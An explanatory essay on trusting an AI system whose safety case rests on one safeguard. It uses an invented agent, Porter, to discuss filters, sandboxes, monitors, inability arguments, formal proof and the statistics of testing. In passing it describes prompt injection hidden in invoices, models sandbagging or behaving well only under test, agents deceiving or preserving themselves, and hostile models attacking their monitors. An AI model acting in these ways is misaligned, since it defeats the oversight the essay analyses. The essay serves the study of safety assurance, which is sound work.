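# Trusting a new AI system when its developer's safety assurance rests on one safeguard

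## What it means for safety assurance to rest on one safeguard

Safety assurance is the argument and evidence a developer offers to justify trust that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers of aircraft, reactors and railways have practised it for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to adopt their methods. An AI developer's assurance may rest mainly on one safeguard, a measure meant to stop the system from causing harm. That safeguard could be the way the company trained the model, a filter, a sealed computing environment, or the model's lack of dangerous skills.

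In an invented example, a company called Larkfield releases Porter, an AI agent, which is a language model that can act as well as answer. Porter reads customers' email, runs code and pays invoices. Larkfield says Porter is safe because a filter blocks dangerous actions. The filter is a second, smaller model that rates each action before Porter carries it out, and ordinary software stops any action rated dangerous. Larkfield's staff tested the filter on 1,000 dangerous actions they had written, and it blocked 990.

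### The safeguard and the reasons for trusting it

The filter is a piece of software, and the assurance is the case Larkfield can make to customers that the filter works. That case consists of the test result and an unstated assumption that dangerous actions in real use will resemble the ones Larkfield's staff thought of. Even if the filter is excellent, customers have no grounds to trust it if nobody has tested it. A poor filter can also pass a test full of easy examples.

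In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), specialists in the assurance of critical software, ask for two separate judgments, one of how safe the system is and one of how confident anyone can be in that assessment. The safety judgment may be a failure rate, such as fewer than one failure per billion hours. The confidence judgment is a degree of belief, so someone who is 95 per cent confident expects to be wrong one time in twenty. Larkfield has published a success rate of 99 per cent but has given no reason to be confident that it will hold outside the test.

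Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from the useful claim people draw from it. "The filter blocked 990 of 1,000 actions written by our staff" is a measurement, while "Porter will not empty a customer's bank account" is the claim a customer cares about. Inferring the claim from the measurement requires a theory of why test results should extend to real use. Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI evaluation lacks such theories, and that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) provide very low confidence.

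### Three senses of "single"

Porter has only one safeguard. Larkfield's argument that Porter is safe has only one leg (a self-contained line of argument and evidence), which is the test. Larkfield is also the only assessor, because it wrote the test, ran it and judged the result.

A developer can add safeguards without adding a second line of evidence that the system is safe. Suppose that customers complain and Larkfield adds three more safeguards: it trains Porter to refuse harmful instructions, runs it in a closed environment and sets up a monitor to watch what it does. Porter now has four layers, and all of them must fail before harm occurs. But Larkfield measures all four by replaying the same 1,000 actions, so its safety argument still rests on one set of tests. If its staff never thought of a criminal who hides instructions to Porter inside an invoice, none of the four scores accounts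 for that attack.

Larkfield could fix this by gathering separate evidence for each layer, such as a line-by-line analysis of the closed environment's code and a trial of the monitor with real customers. It would still be the only assessor if its own employees chose the methods and decided which results to publish. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards in assurance. In traditional critical systems, how independent the checkers must be from the builders depends on how much harm a failure could do. Some AI developers have started to use outside evaluators. OpenAI has signed agreements with four (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

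Conversely, Larkfield could keep only the filter and pay two outside laboratories to test it by unrelated methods. Customers would then have much better reasons for trust, but one undiscovered hole in the filter would still be enough to allow a theft.

### The safeguards that AI developers use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also covers limits on access and on the model's capabilities.

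Safety training changes the model itself. Developers show it examples of refusals, or reward responses that people prefer, so that it refuses harmful requests and keeps to acceptable goals when it works alone. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question whether such training holds up under attack and whether the intended goals persist. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI accepts that, for models still in research, alignment alone cannot yet be relied on to prevent harm.

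Input and output filters sit outside the model and check what users send and what the model is about to output or do. They can stop a dangerous request that the model fails to refuse despite its safety training. They miss anything they weren't built to recognise, including harm spread over many steps that each look innocent. In writing about models that work on long tasks, OpenAI argues that a developer has to ask what outcome a sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed.

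A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach. It can contain a harmful action whether the cause is bad training, a malicious user or a mistake. But it doesn't protect against flaws in the sandbox itself, and a useful agent eventually needs access to something outside it, since Porter cannot pay an invoice without reaching a bank. OpenAI faces the same trade-off when its employees start using a new model for real work. According to 日本時事新聞, the model then gets access to the internet, internal messages and source code, and the company relies less on isolation and more on alignment, filters and monitoring.

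Monitors check a model's actions, written reasoning or internal activity, and raise an alarm or block an action. They can catch failures of the other safeguards, including failures that nobody predicted. An alarm may come after the harm has begun, so a monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how quickly someone responds. It also depends on how much the model reveals. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not.

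Access limits determine who can use a system and which of its abilities they get. A developer may verify its customers, reserve the strongest capabilities for vetted groups or release the system in stages. This reduces the number of people who could misuse the system. It gives little protection if a vetted user turns criminal or someone else gets their password, and none if the model misbehaves when people use it honestly.

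The last safeguard is the model's lack of a dangerous ability. A model that cannot design a weapon cannot help someone else design one, however cleverly they ask, and a developer who relies on this is making an inability argument. The model may lack the ability because it is weak, or because the developer deliberately removed dangerous material from the training data or used "unlearning", which tries to delete specific knowledge after training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a user may restore the missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt or by training the model further on a small dataset, and that a model may work out dangerous information from harmless pieces. It advises developers not to use data filtering alone.

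### Layers and shared causes of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes the whole protection fail. The filter is that part in Porter as first released. Bloomfield and Rushby note that safety requirements for civil aircraft do not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. The usual remedy is defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that the system stays safe if any one of them fails.

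AI developers are adopting this strategy to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. There is less evidence that it works. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a later edition of the review found that current measures do not reliably prevent harm and that evidence from real-world conditions remains limited.

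People often picture defence in depth as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, a model James Reason introduced around 1990 to explain accidents. Each slice is a layer of defence, and each hole is a weakness. The holes change in size and position over time, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up and let a hazard through. Some holes are active failures, such as a Larkfield employee approving a payment that the monitor had flagged. Others are latent, such as a filter threshold that has been badly set since launch. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, from Help Net Security, describes a similar diagram for AI in the International AI Safety Report, in which training safeguards, filters and tracking after release can serve as slices.

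In real systems, two or more layers may fail for the same reason, which is called common-cause failure. The picture can mislead here because it suggests that the holes are scattered at random, so that every added slice makes a clear path less likely. If Larkfield builds its filter and its monitor from the same language model that drives Porter, wording that gets a theft past one of them may get it past all three. An attacker also looks for the place where the holes line up instead of relying on chance.

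Nuclear regulators have long treated common-cause failure, in which several defences fail for the same reason, as a danger in its own right. United States guidance on changes to a power plant calls for checking whether existing defences against such failures remain in place and whether the change could introduce new shared causes. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that adding a component of independent design makes a system more reliable, but they say that it is very hard to work out by how much and that nobody can simply assume the failures are independent.

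The standard measure for a single layer is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. A demand on Porter's filter is an attempt at a dangerous action, so a million harmless invoices provide no evidence about this probability. In Larkfield's test, the filter let through 10 of 1,000 demands, or 1 per cent. That figure applies only to the mix of actions in the test. Attackers will favour the actions that the filter handles worst, and for those the figure could be far higher.

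### The safety case

In several industries, developers have to set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a UK defence standard that defines a safety case as applying to a specific application in a specific operating environment, so a case for Porter as an invoice clerk would not cover Porter as a hospital administrator.

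Habli and colleagues trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators, who had previously checked compliance with rules, began setting goals and leaving operators to show how they would meet them. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a plant know it best and that detailed rules lag behind changing technology. Offshore oil and the railways adopted safety cases after major accidents, and high-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

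A safety case can still be a bad argument. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the practice can degenerate into paperwork, and that critics see no robust evidence that it works as a way to regulate; industries adopted it largely because it looked sensible. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more specifically that developers of advanced AI tend to argue in their safety cases that a model is safe to release because they found nothing wrong with it at release. An aircraft engine is safe, they reply, because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and tests are one step among many. In their view, a proper case for Porter would start with its design and continue until Larkfield retired it, and the 1,000-action test would be a small part of that case.

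### Why a newly built system is a hard case

The maker of a new airliner can draw on long experience with earlier ones and on a good understanding of how each part works. On the day it releases Porter, Larkfield has no operating record for the system and does not know what jobs customers will give it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list the hazards properly without knowing where people will use it, and that nobody understands learned behaviour well enough to verify it against a specification. The developer therefore has to rely on testing the model from the outside.

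Such testing improves once developers have real failures to learn from. After incidents during internal use of a new model, OpenAI paused that use and built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. OpenAI says that better results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. A developer with a new system does not yet have such incidents to build tests from.

A developer may try to use the record of an earlier model instead. If the first Porter worked for a year without a theft, Larkfield could offer that year as evidence that the second Porter is safe. This is reasonable only if the two models are alike in whatever kept customers safe, and a gain in capability can change that. The first Porter may have stayed in its sandbox because it was unable to find the flaw in the wall. The filter may have caught its dangerous actions because the model could not plan well enough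 to split them into harmless-looking steps. If so, the year passed without a theft because of limits that a more capable successor would not have. The same gain in capability would weaken both the sandbox and the filter, and would defeat any argument that the model is safe because it is unable to do harm.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives a related reason for treating safety cases as an aspiration for now: new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to update assurance cases frequently. For Larkfield, that would mean retesting the filter against the new Porter before relying on the old score.

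## The arguments for relying on one strong safeguard

Larkfield could defend its reliance on one safeguard by arguing that Porter is too weak to do serious harm, that people can check one simple barrier more thoroughly than four complicated ones, or that a system built correctly from the start needs no outer defences. It could also argue that extra layers create new dangers or cost more than they save. Engineers have made serious versions of all these arguments, but each depends on a premise that is true only of some systems.

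### Inability: the system cannot cause the harm

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, ask how someone might show that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be in jail, too honest to steal, or an infant who cannot walk. The infant is the most reassuring case, because the diamond is safe without a lock, a guard or any knowledge of the child's character. An inability argument similarly argues that a model is too weak to cause harm. The argument holds even if someone steals the model and removes its safeguards, because the model is still weak. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call inability the simplest and best understood argument that a system will not behave in a certain way.

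AI developers have relied heavily on the limits of their models' capabilities. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. Its tests had shown that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards in place, could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the claim did not cover smaller harms such as a theft from one customer. OpenAI also expected to lose this source of confidence, because it believed it was on the cusp of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

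A developer who argues that its model is unable to cause harm has to make that claim testable. Goemans and colleagues start with a specific harm scenario, such as the model letting someone without technical training attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. They pick the easiest scenarios, because a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. The developer then tests the model on proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the real attack, such as breaking into a practice computer. Clymer and colleagues want the model to fail even after the developer has trained it on human demonstrations of the task, since a model may have skills that ordinary prompting does not bring out.

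The premise is that a model that fails these tasks cannot do the real thing. But failing a test proves much less about a model's abilities than passing one, because the testers may have missed a strategy, or users may later find better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks). A sufficiently advanced model might also hide its ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object that several developers' frameworks treat test results as an upper bound on capability when they are only a lower bound. They were reviewing OpenAI's 2023 framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says that it treats any one-time test as a lower bound.

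Clymer and colleagues reply that a developer can leave a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails at easier versions of the dangerous task. If Porter cannot break into a practice computer with a published weakness, a modest improvement in scaffolding is unlikely to get it through a bank's defences. They give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which has a wide margin and which they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This reply is good for weak models but gets worse as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument strong in the confidence it can give and weak in how far it extends to more powerful systems. An AI system able to do half of economically valuable mental work would probably have some of the dangerous skills as well.

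The argument therefore holds only for a limited time, and a developer who relies on it needs enough warning to build and test a replacement safeguard before it stops holding. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for this. A model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI also committed to start work on safeguards when a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

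In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests over the previous few days had left the company unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. The warning came too late for OpenAI to have stricter security controls in place for all its internal work on Astra, so it paused the work that did not meet them. Eleven days later, a significant number of those workloads were still waiting for the new controls, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI could stop work until the controls were ready because it still controlled the model. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer who has published a model for anyone to download cannot take it back, so its inability argument has to account for years of improvement in other people's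 tools.

Cyber capability is also the area where it would be worst for the argument to stop holding. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might bypass sandboxes and monitors, which would weaken the company's protection against every other risk.

### Simplicity: people can check a small barrier completely

A barrier with three yes-or-no inputs has eight possible cases, so a team can test all of them. Ten interacting parts that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and there are more cases to test if the order in which the parts change matters. On this argument, a developer should put its effort into one barrier that is small enough to get right.

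Suppose that Larkfield drops its filter and asks each customer's bank to refuse any payment from Porter to an account that a person has not approved. The bank's software compares the account number with a list. It does not read Porter's messages, so their wording cannot affect the result, and a more capable Porter is no better at getting past the check unless it can break into the bank or change the list. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such barriers, which they call guards. They point out that a nuclear plant's protection system can detect whether the plant has left its safe region from a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without a detailed picture of the reactor core. A theorem by Littlewood and Rushby about pairing a complicated system with a simple, "possibly perfect" one builds on the same intuition.

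OpenAI followed similar reasoning when it built Control Room, a service that can halt its research jobs. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every job carries an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. OpenAI put the check in that software because it has a few uniform code paths, while researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs. If Control Room goes down, the software refuses all requests.

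The argument holds only if every route to the harm passes through the barrier and the barrier can recognise the harm by a simple test. The bank's list fails both conditions for some harms. Porter could leak a customer's private email without paying anyone, and a fraudster could trick an employee into approving the wrong account. Control Room has a related limit. The switch is simple, but a person or system has to decide when to press it, and OpenAI relies on complicated monitoring systems for that.

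Many harms that worry AI developers have no simple test. Nobody can write a short rule that separates a chemistry student's question from a poisoner's, so developers use a trained model to tell them apart. Larkfield's filter is a language model, and nobody can list all the cases it covers, even though it appears as one small box on a diagram. A developer can't defend such a filter by appealing to simplicity, because that argument applies only to much simpler devices.

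Defenders can reply that a developer should change the task until a simple barrier fits. For example, Larkfield could let Porter draft payments but not send them. This often works, but it makes the product less useful. Engineers can also become very good at checking a barrier and still build one that guards against the wrong thing, as the record in aviation suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, even though the industry checks mostly by reviewing and testing code. They trace the failures to requirements that did not address the real hazards.

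### Safety by design: proof and non-agentic AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems that are safe by design, so that safety does not depend on catching bad behaviour afterwards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model.

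For Porter, the specification might be that no money leaves a customer's account unless it matches an order the customer placed. The world model would describe how orders, invoices and bank transfers work and how Porter's commands change them. The verifier would try to prove that no sequence of inputs, including an invoice with hidden instructions, leads to an unmatched payment. If a complete proof is out of reach, the certificate could instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Writing M for the world model, S for the specification and ε for that limit, the guarantee is:

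P(Porter violates S, if M is correct) ≤ ε

Such a proof would cover attacks nobody had thought to test, as long as M represents them, which is a great advantage over Larkfield's 1,000 examples. Dalrymple and colleagues stress how little testing can rule out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. The researchers also draw an analogy with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

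But the guarantee does not cover cases where the world model M or the specification S is wrong. The chance of harm can be as high as the sum of ε, the chance that the world model leaves out something important, and the chance that the specification permits something harmful. If ε is one in a million and there is a 1 per cent chance that the world model has a fatal gap, the total could be about 1 per cent, and a better proof would hardly change it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, also warn that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow and so allow some catastrophes. Bloomfield and Rushby find that the proposal explicitly addresses only three of the eight steps in building a critical system. The missing steps include hazard analysis and checking the safety requirements, which fail most often.

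Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are hard to write, and suggest several precautions. A developer can use many specifications, or many world models, and require the system to be safe under all of them. The world model can also overestimate the range of what might happen. If Larkfield is unsure whether a supplier's email account is secure, its model can treat the account as controlled by criminals. The model can also allow for Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that nobody can reliably express as a probability.

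These precautions help with doubts that somebody has thought of, but much less when every model omits the same mechanism. A model built on worst-case assumptions throughout will also rule out nearly everything Porter is meant to do. Still, Dalrymple and colleagues are right that testing also rests on assumptions about the world, especially that real use will resemble the tests. A formal method at least requires the developer to write down its assumptions, so outsiders can dispute them. This makes the method most convincing in narrow settings, such as payments, where the rules are already fairly precise. It is much harder to see how anyone would write a world model for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

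Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals, may deceive people or try to preserve themselves if that serves their goals. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai describe its two main parts. One develops theories to explain observations, and the other uses them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. The developer would train both to approximate Bayesian reasoning, which weights each theory by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the evidence.

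If the design works, the system has no goals, which removes the usual motive for misbehaviour such as escaping its sandbox. Bengio and his co-authors also suggest using the system as a guardrail on other AI systems. Larkfield could use it to estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and block the payment if that probability is too high or if the competing theories disagree too much.

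The design depends on a very capable predictor staying free of goals, both during training and in use. Even if it does, a user could write a program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve some aim and then carries out that action. The predictor and the program together would be an agent, so the design protects people from the system's own goals but not from the user's. The predictor would be a very good filter if used as a guardrail, but Porter would still have only one filter. It is also not available yet. Dung and Mai think that researchers need to run substantial experiments to find out whether it can be combined with companies' current training methods.

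### Extra layers can make a system more dangerous

Safety devices can cause accidents. In 1966, part of the fuel melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit after a metal plate that the designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such events are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in unplanned ways and where one failure quickly leads to another. Adding a safety device to such a system creates more interactions, which makes it harder for operators to understand what is happening.

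The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the objection in his work on nuclear weapons and in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Besides hidden interactions, he identified two ways that redundancy can change people's behavior. Staff may take less care if they believe someone else will catch their mistakes. For example, Larkfield's engineers might put off repairing the sandbox because they know a monitor is also in place. Managers may also run the system harder, which offsets the added safety. If a new monitor halved the chance of harm per task and Larkfield responded by giving Porter three times as many risky tasks, the expected number of harmful events would rise by half.

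The number of useful layers can be limited because each layer can itself cause an accident. Suppose that each layer has a 1 in 10 chance of missing an attack, that the layers fail independently, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident. With one attack to stop, the total risk is about 10.1 per cent with one layer, 1.2 per cent with two and 0.4 per cent with three. A fourth layer raises it slightly, to 0.41 per cent, because it adds more risk than it removes. These figures are invented, but in general the early layers usually help a great deal and the case for each further one gets weaker.

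Adding a safeguard to an AI system can create new dangers. A monitor has to read what the model writes, so a hostile model can use its output to attack the monitor. In its August 2026 security changes, OpenAI required stronger isolation for software that could be compromised while processing model outputs. It also improved security by removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing standing privileges.

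Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" take a more hopeful view. On aircraft carriers, for example, crews run dangerous operations with few accidents, and the researchers credit overlapping checks, along with training and a willingness to report mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two schools as complementary. They also describe how engineers can deal with interactions. If a team adds a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, it has to ask what would happen if that system failed, and repeat the analysis until the design stops changing.

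Perrow and Sagan's objection is strongest when layers share equipment, when nobody can say who is responsible for a failure, and when management treats each new layer as permission to take more risk. It is weak against a separate, automatic barrier that nobody adjusts, such as the bank's list of approved accounts. If the bank adds its list while Larkfield keeps its filter and gives Porter no new powers, the objection barely applies. It is therefore a reason for Larkfield to choose and test its layers carefully, but it rarely shows that one layer is safer than two well-separated ones.

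### Cost and speed

Every safeguard uses computing power, delays work or blocks some honest users. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step) and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimated that the system takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models it watches, although the figure varies a lot between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company does not intend to bill customers for it.

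The time lost to safeguards can be a greater burden than the computing they use. OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks on models it meant to release while it strengthened its safeguards, and acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. Under its new rules, staff who receive the highest-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI confirmed that safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment now slow its releases.

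Each added safeguard also adds false alarms. If Porter handles a million honest invoices and one filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, 10,000 customers or suppliers have reason to complain. With four independent layers that each wrongly block 1 per cent, the number rises to about 39,000.

The best version of the cost argument is about whether other developers will adopt the safeguards. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, including any loss of performance, and point out that a higher tax gives developers more reason to avoid it. They give the example of a ban on building AI systems better than those of 2010. The ban would prevent catastrophes if everyone obeyed it, but many developers would not. One safeguard with a low safety tax that the whole industry uses could therefore prevent more harm than four with a high one that only the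 most careful company adopts.

The argument holds only if the extra layer costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose Porter's filter leaves a 1 per cent annual chance of a disaster, and a second layer would cut it to 0.1 per cent for £100,000 a year. If the disaster would cost £50 million, the second layer saves an average of £450,000 a year and is worth buying. If it would cost £1 million, the saving is only £9,000. A developer making this calculation will tend to count its own losses and leave out those of customers and strangers. This omission matters most for the severe harms in OpenAI's framework, where a 20 per cent monitoring bill would be small compared with damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers can reduce the cost of a second layer by using cheap checks on everything and expensive checks on the few cases that look suspicious, as OpenAI's monitoring does.

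### When reliance on one safeguard is reasonable

One safeguard can be enough when the worst harm is small or easy to reverse. Larkfield could reasonably rely on a bank-enforced limit of £500 a day if its customers have agreed to bear a loss of that size, Porter has no other way to hurt them, and someone has checked that the bank really enforces the limit. Payments should also stop if the bank's check stops working.

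For severe harm the conditions are much stricter. Either the model must be far from being able to cause it, as GPT-2 was, or the harm must have only one route, through a barrier simple enough to check completely. People outside the developer should have looked for other routes and tested the assumptions, because even a complete check doesn't help if it tests the wrong requirement. The developer also has to keep testing as the model and its tools improve, have a replacement ready before the safeguard expires, and be able to withdraw the system. Porter's original filter, a learned model that only Larkfield has tested, meets none of these conditions.

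## What probability theory says about one safeguard and several

Larkfield's filter blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous actions. Engineers have short formulas for working out what such a result shows about future use and how much a second safeguard would add. They developed most of these formulas for nuclear reactors and aircraft. The measured failure rate often matters less than the chance that the safety argument rests on a false assumption or that two safeguards fail for the same reason.

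### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a filter fails on each demand with probability p. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that number is very small, a filter as bad as p would almost certainly have failed by now. To claim with confidence c that the failure probability is at most p, a tester therefore needs enough trials to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 1 − c. Solving for n gives:

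n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.001 and c = 99 per cent, n is ln(0.01)/ln(0.999) = −4.605/−0.0010005, or about 4,603. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) uses this number in its example of a test for a protection system's software.

All 4,603 trials have to succeed. If one fails, the tester needs more than 6,600 successes to make the same claim. Larkfield's filter failed ten times in 1,000 trials, so at 99 per cent confidence the company can claim only that it fails on fewer than about 2 per cent of such demands. Stronger claims need proportionally more trials, about 46,000 for one failure in 10,000 demands and 4.6 million for one in a million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) mentions a European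 reactor design whose combined safety systems are claimed to fail once in a billion demands. Checking that directly would take 4.6 billion trials, which nobody could run.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the demands the system will meet in real use. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing which demands to make. Suppose Larkfield's filter stops everything except one odd phrasing, which appears in one in a million of the actions its staff would think of writing. The filter would have a 99.5 per cent chance of passing all 4,603 trials, but a thief who discovers the phrasing would get through every time. He can also learn from each refusal, so his attempts are not independent either.

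Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that probability applies to software reliability, even though a program always fails in the same way on the same input, because people are uncertain about which inputs cause failure and when those inputs will arrive. They compare some people's view that probability has no place in security to the older claim that software reliability is meaningless. Their argument seems right for attacks too, but testing is hard because the trials would have to be a fair sample of what determined attackers will try, and nobody has a list to sample from.

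A model that behaves differently under test causes a worse problem. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that Porter has learned to recognise tests and behaves well only during them. Porter would pass every trial whether it was safe or had learned to do this, so passing is no evidence of which is true. Larkfield should still put the chance at 5 per cent after 4,603 passed trials, and running more would not change that.

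### Doubt about the argument

Let d be the probability that the assumptions behind a safety argument are wrong. If the assumptions hold, the system fails on a demand with probability p. If they are wrong, the argument gives no information about the system, and the most cautious response is to treat failure as certain. The risk on a demand is then:

risk ≤ (1 − d)p + d

With p = 0.0001 and d = 0.05, the risk could be as high as 0.000095 + 0.05, or 0.050095. Doubt about the assumptions accounts for 99.8 per cent of that total. Making the filter ten times better would reduce the total only to 0.05001, while halving the doubt would roughly halve it. To keep the total below one in 1,000 with the same filter, Larkfield would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of its assumptions.

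Bloomfield and colleagues derive this limit by imagining an expert who will say only that they are 95 per cent sure the failure probability is below 0.0001. The most pessimistic belief consistent with that statement puts 95 per cent of the probability at 0.0001 and the other 5 per cent on certain failure. This gives a ceiling on the risk. The true risk is usually lower, because a system can work well even if the argument for it is bad. If a false assumption meant that the filter failed on one demand in ten, the risk would be about 0.0051, which is a tenth of the ceiling but still about 50 times the failure rate that Larkfield claimed.

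The same researchers asked twelve safety experts from several European countries to judge a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three had strong doubts. The rest were about 90 per cent confident that its failure probability was below 0.01. Yet the average failure probability over their whole range of beliefs was 0.01, because a small chance of a much worse system raises the average. Assessors sometimes allow for this by claiming less than the evidence seems to support. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, doubts about how engineers had developed the protection software led to a claim ten times weaker than it would otherwise have been.

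More tests of the same kind do little to remove doubt about the assumptions behind them. After 4,603 successful trials, a tester should still have 1 per cent doubt about the claim even if the assumptions are true. Bloomfield and Littlewood show that a tester who is 99 per cent sure of the assumptions should have a total doubt of up to 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01, or about 2 per cent. Even an endless run of successes would leave up to 1 per cent. To reduce the doubt further, the tester has to check the assumptions or find an argument that does not depend on them.

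### What a second leg adds

Suppose Larkfield has two legs for the same claim. Each has a 5 per cent chance of resting on false assumptions, and either would be enough if its own assumptions were true. The claim is then unsupported only if both rest on false assumptions. If r is the chance of that, the ceiling becomes (1 − r)p + r. If the doubts are independent, r is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and the ceiling drops from 0.0501 to 0.0026. If both legs depend on the same doubtful assumption, as they would if Larkfield tested its filter and then its monitor on the same 1,000 actions, r is still 0.05 and the second leg does not lower the ceiling.

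Bloomfield and Littlewood worked through examples in which each set of assumptions has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Even when a test's assumptions are true, a 10 per cent doubt remains because testers can run only a limited number of trials.

| Argument | Chance that both sets of assumptions are wrong | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One test | no second leg | 81% |
| Two tests, doubts fully shared | 10% | 81% |
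| Two tests, doubts partly shared | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two tests, doubts independent | 1% | 89.1% |
| A test and a mathematical proof, doubts independent | 1% | 98.1% |

The two-test figures never exceed 90 per cent because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound tests prove no more than one. A proof does better because it leaves no statistical doubt if its assumptions are true. The claim can then be false only if the proof's assumptions are wrong (probability 0.1) and the test is misleading (probability 0.19), which gives a doubt of 0.1 × 0.19, or 1.9 per cent. The two legs also affect each other, since a single failure in testing disproves a claim that the software has no faults, and the test would then have to support the whole claim alone.

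Real doubts are rarely independent. If Larkfield learned that its tests did not resemble real use, it should also suspect the specification behind its proof, because either mistake would suggest that its staff do not understand how customers use Porter. Bringing in more people does not guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. It found that physicists were overconfident in the accuracy of their figures, even though they checked each other's work around the world.

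Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, multiply the doubts when two unrelated methods support the same claim. A team that is 95 per cent sure of a claim from testing and 90 per cent sure from analysing the code has doubts of 5 and 10 per cent. The product is 0.5 per cent, so the team can be 99.5 per cent confident in the claim. But if the team is only 90 per cent sure that the methods are unrelated, it multiplies that 99.5 per cent by 0.9, and its confidence drops to about 89.5 per cent.

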